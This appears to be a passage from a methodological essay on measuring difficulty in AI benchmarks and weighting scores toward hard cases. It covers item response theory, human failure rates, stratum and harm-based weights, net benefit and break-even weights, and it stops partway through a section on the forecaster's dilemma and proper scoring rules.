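
METR treats a task as harder if it takes a skilled person longer. In the worked example, hard cases are the ones people rarely get right without AI. Anyone who wants a score to reflect difficulty has to choose a measure of it, and which cases count as hard often depends on which of the usual measures they choose.

| Measure | How to obtain it | What it is good for |
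|---|---|---|
| Human failure rate (1 − h) | Have people try the item without AI | Finding where people need help |
| Human time | Time people on the item, or ask experts to estimate | Judging how much work an AI could save |
| Expert rating | Ask specialists to grade the item | Sorting items that nobody has time to try |
| The model's own rating | Ask the model how hard the item looks | A rough first screen |
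| Failure rate across models | Run many models on the item | Comparing models |

The human failure rate, h, depends on who is tested. Almost every patient may fail a question that most medical students answer correctly, so h should be measured on the kind of people who will hand over the work.

How long a task takes a person is different from how much skill it requires. Searching 300 emails takes a while, but almost anyone can do it. Length can also cause failures by itself, even when every step is easy. Someone who gets each of ten simple sums right 98% of the time will get all ten right only 82% of the time.

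### Estimating difficulty from models' results

Test designers have long used item response theory to estimate the difficulty of exam questions from students' answers, and AI researchers now apply it to models. In its two-parameter form, the chance that a model gets an item right is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and k is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance. METR's curve is a special case, with the logarithm of human time as b and the logarithm of the 50% horizon as θ.

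Suppose one model has an ability of 1 and another an ability of 3, and both try three items.

| Item | b | k | Weaker model (θ = 1) | Stronger model (θ = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 73% | 95% |
| Second | 2 | 1 | 27% | 73% |
| Third | 2 | 3 | 5% | 95% |

The second and third items are equally difficult, but the third separates the two models much better. In practice nobody knows θ, b and k beforehand, so a program looks for the values that best explain which models got which items right. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) then keeps b and k fixed to estimate the ability of a model that wasn't in the original data.

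Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* that an item's difficulty should depend on how capable the models that fail it are, as well as how many fail. If half of a group of weak models fail one item and half of a group of strong models fail another, the second item is harder. But when every model tries every item, the one-parameter version of their method, which uses the same k for all items, ranks items in the same order as their raw failure rates and changes only the spacing between them.

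Knowing b helps evaluators choose items for comparing models. With k = 1, models with abilities of 0 and 1 differ in their chance of success by only 3 percentage points on an easy item with b = −3, but by 24 points on an item with b = 0.5. Sun and colleagues estimated b for the items of 25 benchmarks and found many bunched at certain difficulties. In ten benchmarks, spreading the items evenly would mean moving them by an average of at least a tenth of the full difficulty range. They also prove that if a model improves only at difficulties where a benchmark has no items, its score may not change, however many times someone reruns the test.

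### One scale is not enough

Item response theory doesn't solve the problem with Model A and Model B. Under the formula above, a model with higher ability has a better chance on every item. But Model A is better on routine cases and Model B on hard ones, so no choice of θ, b and k can reproduce both models' results.

If both models take all 1,000 items, the one-parameter version ranks the models by how many they get right, so Model A still comes first. The two-parameter version weights each right answer by k, so Model B would come first if k were more than 1.8 times as high on the hard items as on the routine ones. Neither version gives a model extra credit for an item's difficulty.

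Real models also differ in ways a single scale can't capture. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, analysed the results of 1,348 models on 5,761 reasoning questions. Two of the models differed by only seven right answers overall, yet one did better on questions about adjective order and the other on logical deduction. To describe such differences, the researchers place models and questions on a map. The closer a model is to a question, the better its chance of answering correctly, after allowing for the model's overall ability and the question's difficulty.

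Some of the patterns on the map had little to do with what people find hard. One set of questions about following directions split into two clusters by whether the right answer was "Yes" or "No". Two models had almost the same total score, but one did about 30 points better on a set of questions when the answer was A, and the other did about 35 points better when it was C. The clustering was weaker when the researchers scored the text of the options instead of their letters, so an item can seem hard for a model partly because of how it is scored.

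### Do people and models find the same items hard?

On exam questions, difficulty for models and difficulty for students agree only weakly. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models, from Llama 2 to GPT-5, questions from four exams whose difficulty for real students was known. They estimated each question's difficulty for the models, b, from the models' answers and compared it with the students' difficulty using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders match exactly and about 0 if they are unrelated.

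| Exam | Correlation between b and human difficulty | Items that at least 90% of models solved | The same, among the third hardest for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 0.13 | 75.6% | 70.4% |
| Cambridge English reading | 0.31 | 35.6% | 22.1% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.30 | 45.5% | 25.5% |
| SAT mathematics | 0.39 | 54.6% | 32.2% |

On the medical exam, nearly all the models solved most of the questions that students found hardest, and the share was almost as large as for all questions. Human difficulty was more informative on the other exams. The correlations are low partly because b can hardly distinguish between questions that almost every model solves.

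The opposite disagreement, in which models fail questions that people find easy, was rare. At most 1.3% of the questions in the easiest third for people were answered wrongly by more than half of the models. But Humanity's First Exam showed that such questions exist, especially in visual perception.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, used results from more than 4,000 models on each of six benchmarks to compare b with indirect signs of human difficulty, such as school grade, expert ratings and answer length. Most of the correlations were weak, and some changed direction between benchmarks. For example, the number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 with b on one set of mathematics problems and −0.08 on another. This is weaker evidence of disagreement than the exam results, because school grade and answer length may be poor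 guides to what people find hard.

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, argue that human and AI errors do correlate if researchers use a good proxy for difficulty. They cite the study of 32 models by Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, where errors rose with features such as the number of carries in a sum. Both findings can be right, because a 50-digit sum is harder than a two-digit one for almost any person or machine that does it step by step, while an exam question may be hard for a student only because it depends on an obscure fact that every large model has learned.

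Newer models still fail more often on what people find hard. In *The Shared Word*, van Noord and Voors (2026) wrote Dutch puzzles in which three clues point to one word. For example, a football coach, a drink similar to eggnog and a lawyer all lead to *advocaat*. Three native speakers tried each of the 200 test puzzles.

| People who solved the puzzle | Puzzles | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
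| None of three | 43 | 31.4% | 72.5% |
| One | 47 | 50.0% | 90.4% |
| Two | 53 | 68.6% | 93.4% |
| All three | 57 | 78.9% | 95.3% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting, solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that none of the three people solved, a large gain over GPT-4.1, released about 15 months earlier. GPT-5.6 Sol also made far fewer errors overall, but 53% of them were on these puzzles, compared with 36% of GPT-4.1's. Common words were easier for both people and models, which may partly explain why they failed on some of the same puzzles.

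### Asking a model how hard a question is

A model's own difficulty rating is a poor guide to both how hard people find a question and whether the model will get it wrong, though it would be the easiest measure to obtain. Li and colleagues also showed models each question with its answer and asked how hard students would find it. The average correlation with the true difficulty was 0.28. GPT-5 reached 0.34, less than the older GPT-4.1's 0.44. Telling a model to answer like a weak student usually changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point.

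In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) had models label 1,443 questions from a college admission test as easy, medium or hard. All the large models struggled to recognise the hard questions, and GPT-5.4 tended to underestimate difficulty. ConvBERT, a much smaller model that the researchers trained on questions with known difficulty, matched the true labels better than any of the large models. For judging difficulty, about a thousand questions that students have tried may therefore be more useful than a stronger model's ratings.

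Models did little better at predicting their own mistakes. Li and colleagues found that when a model got one question wrong and another right, it had rated the one it got wrong as harder only 56% of the time on average. Guessing would give 50%. GPT-5 did best, at 67%.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, tested 38 models on 60 graduate economics problems. In a separate request, each model rated the difficulty of every problem from 1 to 10 without solving it. Akimitsu used these ratings to sort the model-problem pairs into four groups, and also tested the models on versions of the problems with an irrelevant passage added.

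| Model's rating of the problem | Accuracy | Accuracy with the irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0–4.0 | 66.6% | 49.0% |
| 4.2–6.5 | 67.7% | 53.4% |
| 6.6–7.5 | 59.4% | 49.1% |
| 7.6–9.5 | 38.1% | 32.0% |

The ratings picked out the hardest group but did little to separate the rest by difficulty. Models were no more accurate on the problems they rated easiest than on the next group. The irrelevant passage also lowered accuracy most on the problems they rated easiest, by 17.6 points, compared with 6.1 in the hardest group. Part of that difference is because models never solved 42% of the problems in the hardest group even without the passage, so accuracy on those couldn't fall.

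On average, models rated the problems slightly easier with the passage than without it, though this difference could be due to chance. Someone who used the ratings to decide which answers to check would have no warning of the extra errors.

### Rating what an item demands

An item can be hard because it requires specialist knowledge, long reasoning or an understanding of what other people believe. A single difficulty score doesn't show which of these an item requires. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) instead rates each item on 18 demands. Each scale runs from 0, where the item doesn't need the ability, to 5 or more, with written descriptions and examples for each level. A puzzle about where someone will look for a marble that another person has secretly moved might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0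 for working with quantities.

GPT-4o rated 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks on the scales, producing a collection called ADeLe, short for annotated demand levels. On a sample, its ratings agreed closely with the consensus of five people, averaging 0.86 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement.

A model's ability on each scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only items where no other demand is higher. Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences and got 62% of the relevant items right. Repeating the most demanding items many times would lower the model's average below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3. Unlike b, these levels also don't change when researchers add new models to the data.

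The ratings also help predict which items a model will get right. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program to do this from an item's 18 levels and how hard the answer is to guess. Given one item the model got right and one it got wrong, the program gave the first a higher chance of success 84% of the time. This fell to 81% on new kinds of task and 75% on benchmarks that weren't in its training data. An average score can't distinguish between such items, since it gives every item the same chance.

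But a demand level isn't a human failure rate. The original rule of thumb was that each further level should divide the share of people who succeed by ten. Romero and colleagues checked this against human test results and estimated that the share falls about 32-fold per level for the volume of work, 5-fold for knowledge, and hardly at all for comprehension. These figures are rough because the researchers used language models to extrapolate from the people tested to the whole world. Where they could check this method, by extrapolating from part of a test's participants to all of them, it was off by 3 to 4 points on one set of reasoning tests and by 12 to 16 on an international school test.

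In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) argue that using a language model to rate questions for language models isn't circular, because the rating model only applies descriptions that human experts wrote. Applying those descriptions is a narrower task than predicting how students will do, so the poor results on student difficulty don't prove that the ratings are unreliable. People should still check a sample of them, particularly at the high levels.

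Prunty and colleagues used similar scales to compare six AI systems with the needs of real jobs. They asked 410 employees to rate how important each ability was to their work, reasoning that people know their jobs better than they can predict an AI's performance. Because the ratings don't measure how much of each ability the work requires, the results can suggest where to try an AI first, but not whether it is good enough.

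### Matching the measure to the purpose

The right measure for finding where people need help is h. People may still need a lot of help with an item that has a low b, and AI may already provide it. If people working alone solve a case 30% of the time and an AI solves it 98% of the time, handing it over raises their success rate by 68 percentage points. Someone who chose hard cases by b would leave this one out, because hardly any model fails it.

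Measuring h well requires testing more than a few people on each item. If each person has a 30% chance of solving an item, three people will all fail about a third of the time. So some of the 43 Dutch puzzles that nobody solved are probably solvable for many Dutch speakers.

None of the five measures of difficulty gives the detection rate, d. The Dutch puzzles are hard to solve, but a reader can test a proposed word against the three clues, so many wrong answers are probably easy to spot. To measure d, people have to check a model's outputs.

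The right measure for telling models apart is b, but only after someone has used h and d to decide which cases matter. If nearly every model solves those cases, the results can't be used to rank the models, but they still show what users mainly need to know, which is whether models can handle those cases. Replacing them with cases that have a higher b would rank the models more clearly, but possibly on work that nobody needs help with.

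## How can a score be weighted toward the cases that matter?

After someone has sorted a benchmark's items into strata, they still have to decide how much each stratum should count. With two strata, this comes down to one number. If w is the weight on hard cases and 1 − w is the weight on routine ones, the two models' scores, in per cent, are

Model A: 98 − 38w

Model B: 94 − 14w

Average accuracy sets w to 10%, the share of hard items in the test, so it puts Model A ahead. Most alternatives choose w differently.

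### Scores by stratum

The simplest alternative to choosing w is to report the accuracy on each stratum separately, which gives 98% and 60% for Model A, and 94% and 80% for Model B. Readers can then apply whatever weights they like. But separate scores rank two models only if one of them scores higher on every stratum, and a reader faced with fifty strata will probably just average them by eye.

An evaluator who wants a single number can give each of the k strata the same weight:

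score = (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₖ) / k

where each a is the accuracy on one stratum. Model A then scores 79% and Model B 87%. The weakness of this scheme is that the result depends on how someone draws the strata. Suppose a company that sells Model A divides the 900 routine items into six kinds, on all of which each model is equally accurate, and leaves the hard items as one. The weight on hard cases drops from a half to a seventh, and Model A leads again, by 92.6% to 92.0%.

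The worst-stratum score is a model's accuracy on the stratum where it does worst, which is 60% for Model A and 80% for Model B. *Utility is in the Eye of the User* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2020) recommends that leaderboards report performance on the worst-off group, an idea taken from the philosopher John Rawls. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky expect this to give developers a reason to improve that group's results. The score makes most sense when the strata are groups of people, because accurate results for one group don't compensate another for errors.

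A worst-stratum score can miss mistakes on routine cases, which also matter to a person whose work includes both kinds. If Model A's accuracy on routine cases fell from 98% to 61%, it would make 333 more mistakes per 1,000 cases, but its worst-stratum score would still be 60%. A buyer can partly fix this by setting a minimum accuracy for routine cases, such as 90%, and ranking the models that meet it by their accuracy on hard cases.

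The lowest of many scores is also low partly by chance. If a model's true accuracy is 80% on each of ten strata, and each stratum has 20 test items, its lowest stratum score will be about 66% on average.

### Weights that rise with difficulty

An evaluator can instead give each item its own weight v:

score = (sum of v over the items the model got right) / (sum of v over all items)

If v is 1 − h, the rate at which people fail an item without AI, then in the worked example v is 3% for routine items and 70% for hard ones. Each hard item then counts about 23 times as much as a routine one, and Model A scores 70.6% while Model B scores 83.9%.

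Ghosh (2026), in *When the Test Stops Telling the Truth*, gives an example of two models that both average 70% accuracy. One does better on hard items and the other on easy ones, so a score that gives hard items more weight separates them, at 81% and 59%. But which model is better depends on the user. The one that scores 81% fails many easy items, so someone whose work is mostly easy would be worse off with it.

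A question can also be difficult without being important. Few people know or need to know who came second in a forgotten chess tournament, but a score weighted by difficulty alone would give a model a lot of credit for the right answer.

Weights also multiply scoring mistakes. Ghosh cites results for Minerva, a Google model for mathematics, which sometimes reached the right final answer by wrong reasoning. This happened in under 5% of cases at the easiest level and 30% at the hardest. A test that marks only the final answer therefore gives the most undeserved credit on the hardest problems, which have the highest weights.

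Epoch AI's general index of AI capabilities infers how hard each benchmark is from the results of models tested on several benchmarks, rather than having people set the difficulty by hand. Item response theory does much the same for single questions. Good results on harder benchmarks are more informative about a model's general capability. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field. A buyer in that field would do better to look at results on benchmarks that cover it.

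### Weights based on harm

A user who cares about consequences can work out the expected loss directly, as the sum over strata of

f × (1 − a) × (1 − d) × L

where f is how often that kind of case comes up in the user's work, and L is the stakes. This is the undetected-error rate with stakes added. With equal stakes and the test's own mix of cases, it gives 33.8 undetected errors per 1,000 for Model A and 21.4 for Model B. An accuracy score with 47% of the weight on hard cases would rank the models in the same way, at 80.1% and 87.4%.

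This formula addresses the objection about frequent cases because it includes f. When fewer than about 1 in 41 of a user's cases are hard, Model A leaves fewer undetected errors than Model B, even though people catch only 20% of Model A's errors on hard cases.

Its weakness is that it needs many inputs. Few organisations have measured detection rates, and estimates of the stakes can be guesswork. Rough inputs may still be good enough to choose between models. With the test's mix of cases, Model A would be the better choice only if an undetected routine error did more than 4.4 times as much damage as an undetected error on a hard case.

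Medical researchers have weighted errors by how much harm they do for years. The usual measure is net benefit, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006 as part of decision curve analysis. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) explains it with an imaginary study of men whose blood test suggests possible prostate cancer. Ten in every 100 have the aggressive kind that needs early treatment, and a biopsy would find it. A second test could pick out which men should have the biopsy. It detects 40% of the aggressive cancers and correctly clears 90% of the other men.

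Out of 100 men, ten of whom have cancer, the second test finds four of the cancers and sends nine men for a biopsy they don't need. It is right about 85 of the 100. A doctor who never ordered a biopsy would miss all ten cancers but still have a higher average accuracy, because he would be right about the other 90 men.

Net benefit is

(true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × p / (1 − p)

where n is the number of patients and p is the lowest risk of cancer at which the doctor would do a biopsy. A doctor who sets p at 10% is willing to do ten biopsies to find one cancer, which implies that missing a cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. At that threshold the second test has a net benefit of 0.03, equivalent to finding three cancers per 100 men with no unnecessary biopsies. Never doing a biopsy scores 0, and so does giving everyone one.

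The threshold p acts as a weight, but doctors can choose it more easily than they can say how many times worse a missed cancer is than an unnecessary biopsy. Because doctors and patients would choose different thresholds, researchers plot net benefit over a range of them. In this example, giving every man a biopsy does better than using the second test if p is below about 7%, which means a missed cancer counts more than 13 times as much as an unnecessary biopsy. Vickers and colleagues would recommend a test if it does best across the whole range of preferences that doctors consider reasonable.

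Net benefit also accounts for errors in the size of a model's risk estimates, which some other measures miss. If the estimates were all ten times too low, the model's AUC would stay the same, because the patients would still be ranked in the same order. But a man with a 40% risk would hear that it was 4% and might turn down a biopsy he needed. Missed biopsies like this would lower the model's net benefit.

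The method is now well established. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) reviews 32 measures for medical AI and lists a measure of clinical usefulness, such as net benefit, among the few that researchers should always report.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky make a similar case for language models, using the economic idea of utility, the benefit someone gets from a product. A model gets credit on a leaderboard only for moving up the ranking, while a user may benefit from any improvement and may also care about cost or speed. If simple systems score around 80% on a task and the leader scores 92%, a small, cheap model that scores 85% could be ideal for many people, but a leaderboard gives developers little reason to build it.

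Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suggest an interface where users set the weights themselves and each gets a personal leaderboard ranked to match. If a group of users shares a goal, a leaderboard's designers could ask those users how much they would pay for a given improvement, or infer their weights from the models they already use. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky concede that usage data are rarely public and that people may choose models without knowing all the facts. Their main examples of neglected qualities are size and speed, but users could weight strata of test cases in the same way.

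### The worst share of cases

Banks often measure risk by expected shortfall, the average loss over the worst few per cent of outcomes. The equivalent for an AI system is its mean accuracy on the fraction q of cases where it is least likely to succeed.

With q at 10%, only the hard cases count, and the scores are 60% and 80%. With q at 20%, half of the cases that count are hard and half are routine, so the scores are 79% and 87%. With q at 100%, the score equals average accuracy. Model B leads for any q below 60%. This score changes more gradually than the worst-stratum score, and splitting a stratum into pieces with the same accuracy doesn't change it.

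However, someone has to choose q, and the calculation needs the model's chance of success on each case, which can't be determined from one right or wrong answer. If an evaluator used the worst tenth of the actual results instead, that tenth would contain all of a model's mistakes. Model A would score 42% and Model B 26%, only because Model B made more mistakes in total. The evaluator therefore has to estimate the chances of success from the results within each stratum or from repeated tries at each case.

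### The break-even weight

The scores in the worked example vary widely, but Model B scores best under every scheme that gives hard cases much more weight than average accuracy does.

| Scheme | Weight on hard cases | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 10% | 94.2% | 92.6% |
| Break-even | 16.7% | 91.7% | 91.7% |
| Chance of missing an error (1 − d) | 47% | 80.1% | 87.4% |
| Equal weight per stratum | 50% | 79.0% | 87.0% |
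| Worst 20% of cases | 50% | 79.0% | 87.0% |
| Human failure rate (1 − h) | 72% | 70.6% | 83.9% |
| Worst stratum | 100% | 60.0% | 80.0% |

The two models tie when hard cases carry one sixth of the weight. In general, if one model leads by r points on routine cases and the other leads by g points on hard ones, the break-even weight is

r / (r + g)

which here is 4 / (4 + 20).

Equal weights are as arbitrary as any others, since they only reproduce whatever mix of items the test's makers happened to collect. Still, the common objection that any choice of weights is arbitrary has some merit. The makers of a general benchmark usually fix its mix before anyone knows which product it will favour, whereas a company that picks its weights after seeing the results can look for a set that puts its own model first, as the seller of Model A did by dividing the routine cases into six. Ghosh recommends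 publishing the weights, justifying them with evidence such as human success rates, and checking whether other reasonable weights would change the ranking.

Much of this argument is unnecessary, because buyers need to settle only whether hard cases deserve more or less than the break-even weight of one sixth. A buyer who gives hard cases 30% of the weight and one who gives them 70% should both choose Model B.

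The question is more natural when put in terms of mistakes. Per 1,000 cases, Model B makes 36 more mistakes than Model A on routine cases and 20 fewer on hard ones. Choosing Model B therefore means accepting 1.8 extra routine mistakes for each mistake avoided on a hard case. Like a doctor asked about biopsies, a buyer can probably say whether that is a good trade without naming an exact weight.

Medical researchers already report scores that weight some errors more heavily than others. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* plots a model's net benefit over a range of thresholds. The threshold sets how much a missed cancer counts relative to an unnecessary referral, from about 19 times as much at one end of the main range to about 2.3 times at the other. Reporting a single threshold would have hidden how much the result depends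 on this weighting.

A break-even weight is only as precise as the test results used to calculate it. If there are 100 hard items and the two models' mistakes are independent, a 95% confidence interval for Model B's lead on hard cases runs from about 8 to 32 points. The break-even weight could therefore be anywhere from 11% to 34%, even before allowing for uncertainty about the routine cases. This range doesn't matter to someone who puts 70% of the weight on hard cases, but someone who puts 25% on them can't be sure which model is better.

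That person may still have to choose. Vickers and colleagues argue that it is generally rational to choose the option with the higher expected benefit, whether or not the difference is statistically significant. If one bus route home has taken 30 minutes on average and another 35, a person in a hurry should take the faster one. By the same reasoning, a buyer who gives hard cases 25% of the weight should pick Model B today, or test more hard cases if the decision can wait.

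With more than two strata, there is no single break-even weight. An evaluator can still report how often the ranking changes across many random sets of weights, as aiXamine did. If one model is better on every stratum, no set of weights can reverse the order.

### Measuring how evenly a model performs

Weighting changes a model's score only when its accuracy varies between strata. In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) propose Harmony, a measure of how evenly a model performs across the parts of a benchmark. They computed it for 36 models on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks.

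To find the parts, they grouped questions that a given model treats alike, judging by the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. Each of the k groups then gets a share p, proportional to

s × exp(−((a − m) / b)²)

where s is the group's share of the questions, a is the model's accuracy on the group, m is its average accuracy, and b reflects the typical spread between groups. Harmony is

−(sum of p × log p) / log k

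It is 1 when the groups are the same size and the model is equally accurate on all of them. It falls when a few groups dominate the benchmark or when accuracy on some groups is far from the average.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues then removed questions that closely resembled others. The models' accuracy hardly changed on benchmarks with high Harmony but often changed significantly on those with low Harmony, which suggests that the original average on the latter had depended on an uneven mix of questions. However, they removed up to half of the questions from the benchmarks with the lowest Harmony and as few as 5% from those with the highest, so some of the difference may reflect how many questions they removed.

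Average accuracy can also hide progress. As two versions of the model OLMo 2 trained further, their Harmony dipped and then rose steadily, while their average accuracy barely improved.

In college biology, where Harmony was higher than in college physics, the Qwen3 models ranked in almost the same order on every part of the test as they did overall. In physics, Qwen3-14B beat the smaller Qwen3-4B overall, by 69.6% to 58.8%, but scored lower on special relativity (57.1% to 71.4%) and electromagnetism (66.7% to 83.3%). Judging by the percentages, there were only 14 questions on relativity and six on electromagnetism, so the smaller model led by just two questions on the first topic and one on the second.

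Harmony has a more basic limitation. Because b grows with the spread between groups, shrinking every gap by the same proportion doesn't change the measure until the gaps are very small. In the worked example, the published formula gives 0.17 for both models, although the gap between routine and hard cases is 38 points for Model A and 14 for Model B. A low value is a reason to look at the separate scores, but it can't replace them.

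Uzunoğlu and colleagues recommend reporting Harmony alongside accuracy, and warn that people could rebalance a benchmark to hide a model's failures. For example, someone could raise both scores by deleting the questions the model most often gets wrong.

### Do the weights change the ranking?

One objection to reweighting is that it seldom changes which model comes first, because models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* provides good evidence for this. It reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and still 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds, such as mathematics and coding.

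In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) found that all twelve benchmarks on a July 2026 leaderboard were positively correlated with one another, with an average rank correlation of 0.79. Four of the twelve test professional work or multi-step tool use. When Zhu left out each of these four in turn, models' average scores on the other eleven predicted 77% of the variation in their scores on the omitted benchmark.

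Statisticians call this pattern a general factor, a single underlying quantity that accounts for most of the differences between models. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), a single component accounts for 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks.

Models also tend to keep their rank when the test data changes. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) tested image classifiers on pictures that differed from their training data, including satellite images and wildlife photographs. Models that were more accurate on familiar pictures were usually more accurate on these too. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet, an image benchmark. On one of them, none of the eleven best models moved by more than one place in the ranking.

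All this supports using averages to track progress in a field, but not to decide whether a system is good enough for a particular job, because a ranking doesn't show a system's error rate. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that the ranking of models on ImageNet carries over to other image tests much better than their error rates do.

Suppose Model B were the best of twenty models on every kind of case. It would rank first under any weighting, but it would still get 20% of hard cases wrong. If people caught a fifth of those errors, 16 in every 100 hard cases would end in an undetected error. A hospital or law firm might find that unacceptable, even though the other nineteen models were worse. Similarly, in the document-editing experiment by Laban and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best overall but was ready for only 11 of the 52 domains.

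Rankings also carry over less well as the new data differ more from the old. *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (2025) found a correlation of 0.99 between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on two close variants, but only about 0.6 for sketches, artistic renditions and pictures chosen to be difficult. Miller and colleagues also found weaker relationships in some cases, including the classification of tissue samples from different hospitals.

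Two benchmarks can also correlate strongly across all models yet disagree about the few that a buyer is considering. Some of Epoch AI's data run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two in the same order. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks tend to correlate more strongly for this reason when the models tested have a wide range of release dates. In Zhu's data, the general factor closely followed release date. Adjusting for date lowered its share of the common variation from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the estimate was uncertain enough that there may have been no drop.

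Even without any adjustment, two benchmarks with a rank correlation of 0.79 will put about one pair of models in five in opposite orders, if scores follow a bell curve. Most of those pairs will be close competitors like Model A and Model B.

The disagreements may also follow a pattern. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a second, much smaller component in its data, of borderline statistical significance. Models that score high on it do well at agentic tasks but worse at vision and mathematics than their general ability would suggest. Zhu found that describing each model with three numbers predicted its score on a missing benchmark slightly better than using a single average, raising the explained variation on the four work-related benchmarks from 77% to 81%. That advantage held for the two linear methods Zhu tried but disappeared with two others that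 predicted less well.

Zhu concludes that leaderboards should report benchmarks separately, and that buyers should compare models released at about the same time.

### Releasing the results for every item

To apply their own weights, users need to know which items each model got right. Often they can't even tell how an evaluator produced a published score. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 100,000 published results from 5,816 models. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half of cases.

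Reuel and colleagues built a tool that traces each published score to the part of the benchmark it came from. For example, it shows that GPT-5's score of 0.994 on "MATH" refers to the advanced mathematics part of a version called MATH-500. This helps users whose strata match the parts that the benchmark's makers chose, but other users need the separate items.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that evaluators should publish item-level data by default, including each item's content, the model's exact input, settings and response, and the score. To show that this is feasible, the researchers built OpenEval, an archive with more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. Coverage is uneven, with 11 to 252 models per dataset. But a user could pick the items that resemble their own work, compare the models that answered them, and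 see how the ranking changes with different weights.

The archive also helps to find items that should get no weight. On a sound item, models that do well on the rest of the test should succeed more often than models that do badly. For one item in MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, the correlation between success on that item and the score on all the others was 0.84. Other items had correlations near or below zero, which can be a sign of an ambiguous question or a wrong answer key. If a flawed item looks difficult, a score that favours hard items will give it extra weight.

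Strata found by computer need similar checks. The researchers looked for clusters in a test of simple deduction. In a typical question, the model is told that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, and must name what Emily fears. The items fell into three clusters that had little to do with reasoning. All 240 items with the answer "sheep" were in one cluster, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" were in another. Nearly all of the "mouse" and "cat" items made up the third. Giving extra weight to the worst-scoring cluster would partly have rewarded models for tending to name a particular animal.

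A common worry is that published items will end up in training data, letting future models memorise the answers. The researchers reply that secrecy makes contamination harder to detect, and that a public list of items would help developers filter them out. They also accept compromises, such as keeping some items private, verifying who gets access, or delaying release for a fixed period. Their argument works best for developers who want to avoid contamination. Others could train on a public archive more easily than on a private test, so private items will still be necessary for important decisions.

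The other common objection is the extra work. Evaluators have to convert, check and upload the data, and someone has to pay to store and maintain the archive. Evaluators don't have to run the models again, though, because they already have the responses they used to compute the average.

Publishing every response would still leave out some of what a user needs. Weights based on detection rates would require separate tests with people. An archive of responses also can't supply cases that no benchmark contains. A law firm could put all the weight on legal work and still have very few examples.

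## How should difficult test cases be chosen, and how many are needed?

Weighting can't help much when a test contains only a handful of the cases that matter, so someone has to collect more of them. Choosing cases because they ended badly, such as missed cancers, surprise storms and questions that models got wrong, can make a bad system look better than a good one.

### If only disasters count

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) points out that the public tends to judge forecasters after a disaster. An earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, killed 309 people in 2009, and a court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for not warning the public. Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015. A forecaster who expects to be judged only after disasters should always predict one, a problem the paper calls the forecaster's dilemma.

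Suppose a forecaster announces a probability p of a storm, and pays a penalty of (1 − p)² if the storm comes and p² if it doesn't. This is the Brier score, and lower is better. If the true chance of a storm is 10%, the average penalties are:

| Announced chance | All days | Storm days only |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0 |

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can't expect to improve their score by announcing something other than what they believe. The Brier score is proper when storm forecasts are scored on every day, but if they are scored only on days when a storm occurred, forecasters do best by forecasting a storm every day.

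Giving storm days extra weight, instead of ignoring the other days, is a milder form of the same mistake. If a storm day counts nine times as much as any other day, a forecaster who believes the chance is 10% should announce 50%. In general, if g(y) is the probability the forecaster really gives to outcome y, and w(y) is the weight on that outcome, the best forecast to announce is

f(y) = w(y) g(y) / ∫ w(z) g(z) dz

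This equals g(y) only if the weight is the same for every possible outcome. Weights that vary by outcome reward forecasters for overstating the probability of the outcomes with the most weight.

The solution is to put the weight somewhere else. For a quantity such as temperature, a forecast can give a probability for every possible value, and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is a standard way to judge it:

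CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

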